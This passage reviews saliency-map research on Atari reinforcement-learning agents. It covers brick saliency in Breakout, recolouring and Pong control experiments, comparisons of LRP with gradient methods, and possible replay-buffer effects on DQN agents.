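The difference was consistent across agents. A test compared how far apart the profiles were for agents trained with the same algorithm and for agents trained with different ones. It measures separation from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and gave 0.90 in Breakout and 0.80 to 0.93 across the study's four games. The p-value of 0.01 is the lowest possible with 99 random reshuffles, so it may understate the evidence.

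An agent can have a high brick share and still play well. QR-DQN's brick share was similar to DQN's, but QR-DQN reached a score of about 400, as A2C and PPO did, while DQN levelled off at about 200.

The revised version of the paper also tests the effect of object size, using A2C agents in a custom version of Pong. Doubling the size of the ball substantially raised its share of the saliency even before training. Beylier and colleagues accept that part of this effect comes from the measurement. Changing the objects' speed is a cleaner test because it doesn't change their appearance. When only the ball moved faster, trained agents had a larger share of saliency on their own paddle, which is hard to explain by the paddle's area.

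Another Pong experiment compared two balls. In one version, only the first ball earned rewards, and the agents' saliency favoured that ball. In the other, hitting the second ball also earned a reward, and the preference reversed. Twenty agents per version then played 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls, and they mostly went for the one with the larger share of saliency. Swapping the colours didn't change the preference. This is good evidence that object totals can reflect what an agent learned in training. However, rewards weren't the only difference between the versions, because the second ball also passed through the opponent's paddle in the version where it earned rewards, according to the paper's appendix.

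### Recolouring the bricks

To check the brick result against behaviour, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. They measured

Δr = (score with new colours − normal score) / normal score

so an agent that falls from 400 points to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. Each score was an average over ten games, and they tested all ten agents of each algorithm after every million training steps. DQN and QR-DQN agents approached −1 during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any algorithm.

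This experiment is evidence, independent of the saliency maps, that DQN agents depend on the bricks. The control makes it unlikely that the agents fail whenever a few hundred pixels change. The result also fits the prediction from the maps, whereas most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues reviewed had no such experimental support.

If a DQN agent fails when the bricks are recoloured, it depends on how the bricks look. The networks receive grey frames, so a new colour changes only the bricks' grey level and leaves the layout of the wall the same. The agent may fail because it uses the bricks to plan its shots, or because unfamiliar grey levels disturb filters that it also needs to find the ball. Removing a few bricks and keeping the rest in their normal colour would help to distinguish these explanations, since such walls appear all the time in normal play.

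The size of the score drop is also a poor measure of the brick share. A DQN's Q-values often differ only slightly, so a moderate disturbance may reorder the actions at many steps. A fall of nearly 100% doesn't mean that the bricks matter more than the ball, because removing the ball would presumably do just as much damage.

### What the gradient versions add

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a perturbation method. For each method, they used five agents per algorithm in Breakout and Space Invaders. They computed the gradient and SmoothGrad maps from the last hidden layer rather than from a Q-value.

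Adding up the gradients of hidden units can rank pixels differently from the gradient of a Q-value. In the three-pixel network from the earlier sections, the hidden units' gradients at s0 are (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Their sum is (2, 1, 0), which ranks x1 above x2. The gradient of Q(right) is (2, 4, 0), which ranks x2 first because the output layer gives the second unit four times the weight of the first. A hidden unit can also respond strongly to the bricks but have little effect on any Q-value.

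With all four methods, DQN and QR-DQN agents had a strong preference for the bricks, the profiles differed between algorithms, and the shares developed in broadly similar ways during training. The percentages varied between methods, so "about 60%" is a result for LRP and doesn't carry over to a gradient map.

SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share of the saliency in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. Beylier and colleagues suspect that saliency from the ball or the score spreads into the brick area and that averaging amplifies it. The size of the brick area may be part of the reason, because even faint saliency across the wall adds up to a large total.

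In custom Pong, the gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps of A2C agents put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while LRP put more of it on the objects. The preference for one ball over the other appeared with every method but was clearest with LRP. The other three methods also put more saliency on the agent's displayed score than LRP did, possibly because saliency from a paddle near the top of the screen spread onto it.

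Beylier and colleagues cite LRP's focus on objects as support for choosing it, but this is a weak argument because it shows only that the map matches people's labels, not that it matches the network. A large share of saliency on the background isn't always noise. In the invented frame above, the background gets 67% of the saliency but makes up 87% of the pixels, so its average derivative is lower than that of every object. Some background saliency may also mark places where an object would matter if it were there.

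Lapuschkin and colleagues computed ordinary gradient maps for their six DQNs and found the largest values around the ball rather than on it. They suggest that these values mark where the ball would have to be to change the Q-values most.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that LRP and gradients disagreed about the tunnel. With LRP, the relevance of cleared bricks in the outer columns rose until about the 80th of 200 training epochs, which they interpreted as the agent learning to dig tunnels. The gradient maps of all six networks gave the tunnel no weight at any stage. The researchers count this against gradients, but they didn't move or fill the tunnel to check the LRP result, so the comparison doesn't show which map was right. Still, gradients can miss things that matter, so a gradient-based study that found no tunnel would be poor evidence that the agent ignored it.

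### Why the algorithms might differ

DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a memory of past steps, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. The buffer may be part of the cause, because its size can affect which parts of the screen a map marks. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared DQNs with memories of 50,000, one million and five million steps. The DQN with the largest memory gave the most relevance to the tunnel area, and the one with the smallest gave the least. With the largest memory, relevance also shifted to the tunnel area later and more abruptly, which they attribute to the many early games still in the memory.

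That experiment measured the cleared bricks, not the ones still standing, so it doesn't show that the buffer raises the brick share. Beylier and colleagues gave their DQN and QR-DQN agents the same buffer size, 100,000 steps, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 60% and 20% the buffer explains. They define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its settings, and several settings differed at once. For example, A2C and PPO agents trained on 100 copies of the game in parallel. PPO used a discount factor of 0.98 and the others used 0.99, but this can't be the main cause of the gap, since A2C also had a low brick share.

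The agents' outputs also differ. A Q-value includes the value of the state, which depends on the number of bricks left because that affects how many points the agent can still score. Action probabilities only need to be highest for the right move. Beylier and colleagues describe the output that LRP divides up as the agent's policy, so for A2C and PPO, LRP apparently starts from the action scores. Part of the difference between the maps could therefore come from comparing reward predictions with action choices. Applying LRP to the A2C and PPO agents' value estimates on the same frames would show how large that part is.

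The recolouring result doesn't have this problem, because it compares game scores. The recolouring test could also help isolate the cause. If the buffer makes DQN agents depend on the bricks, changing the buffer's size should change how much of their score they lose when the bricks are recoloured.
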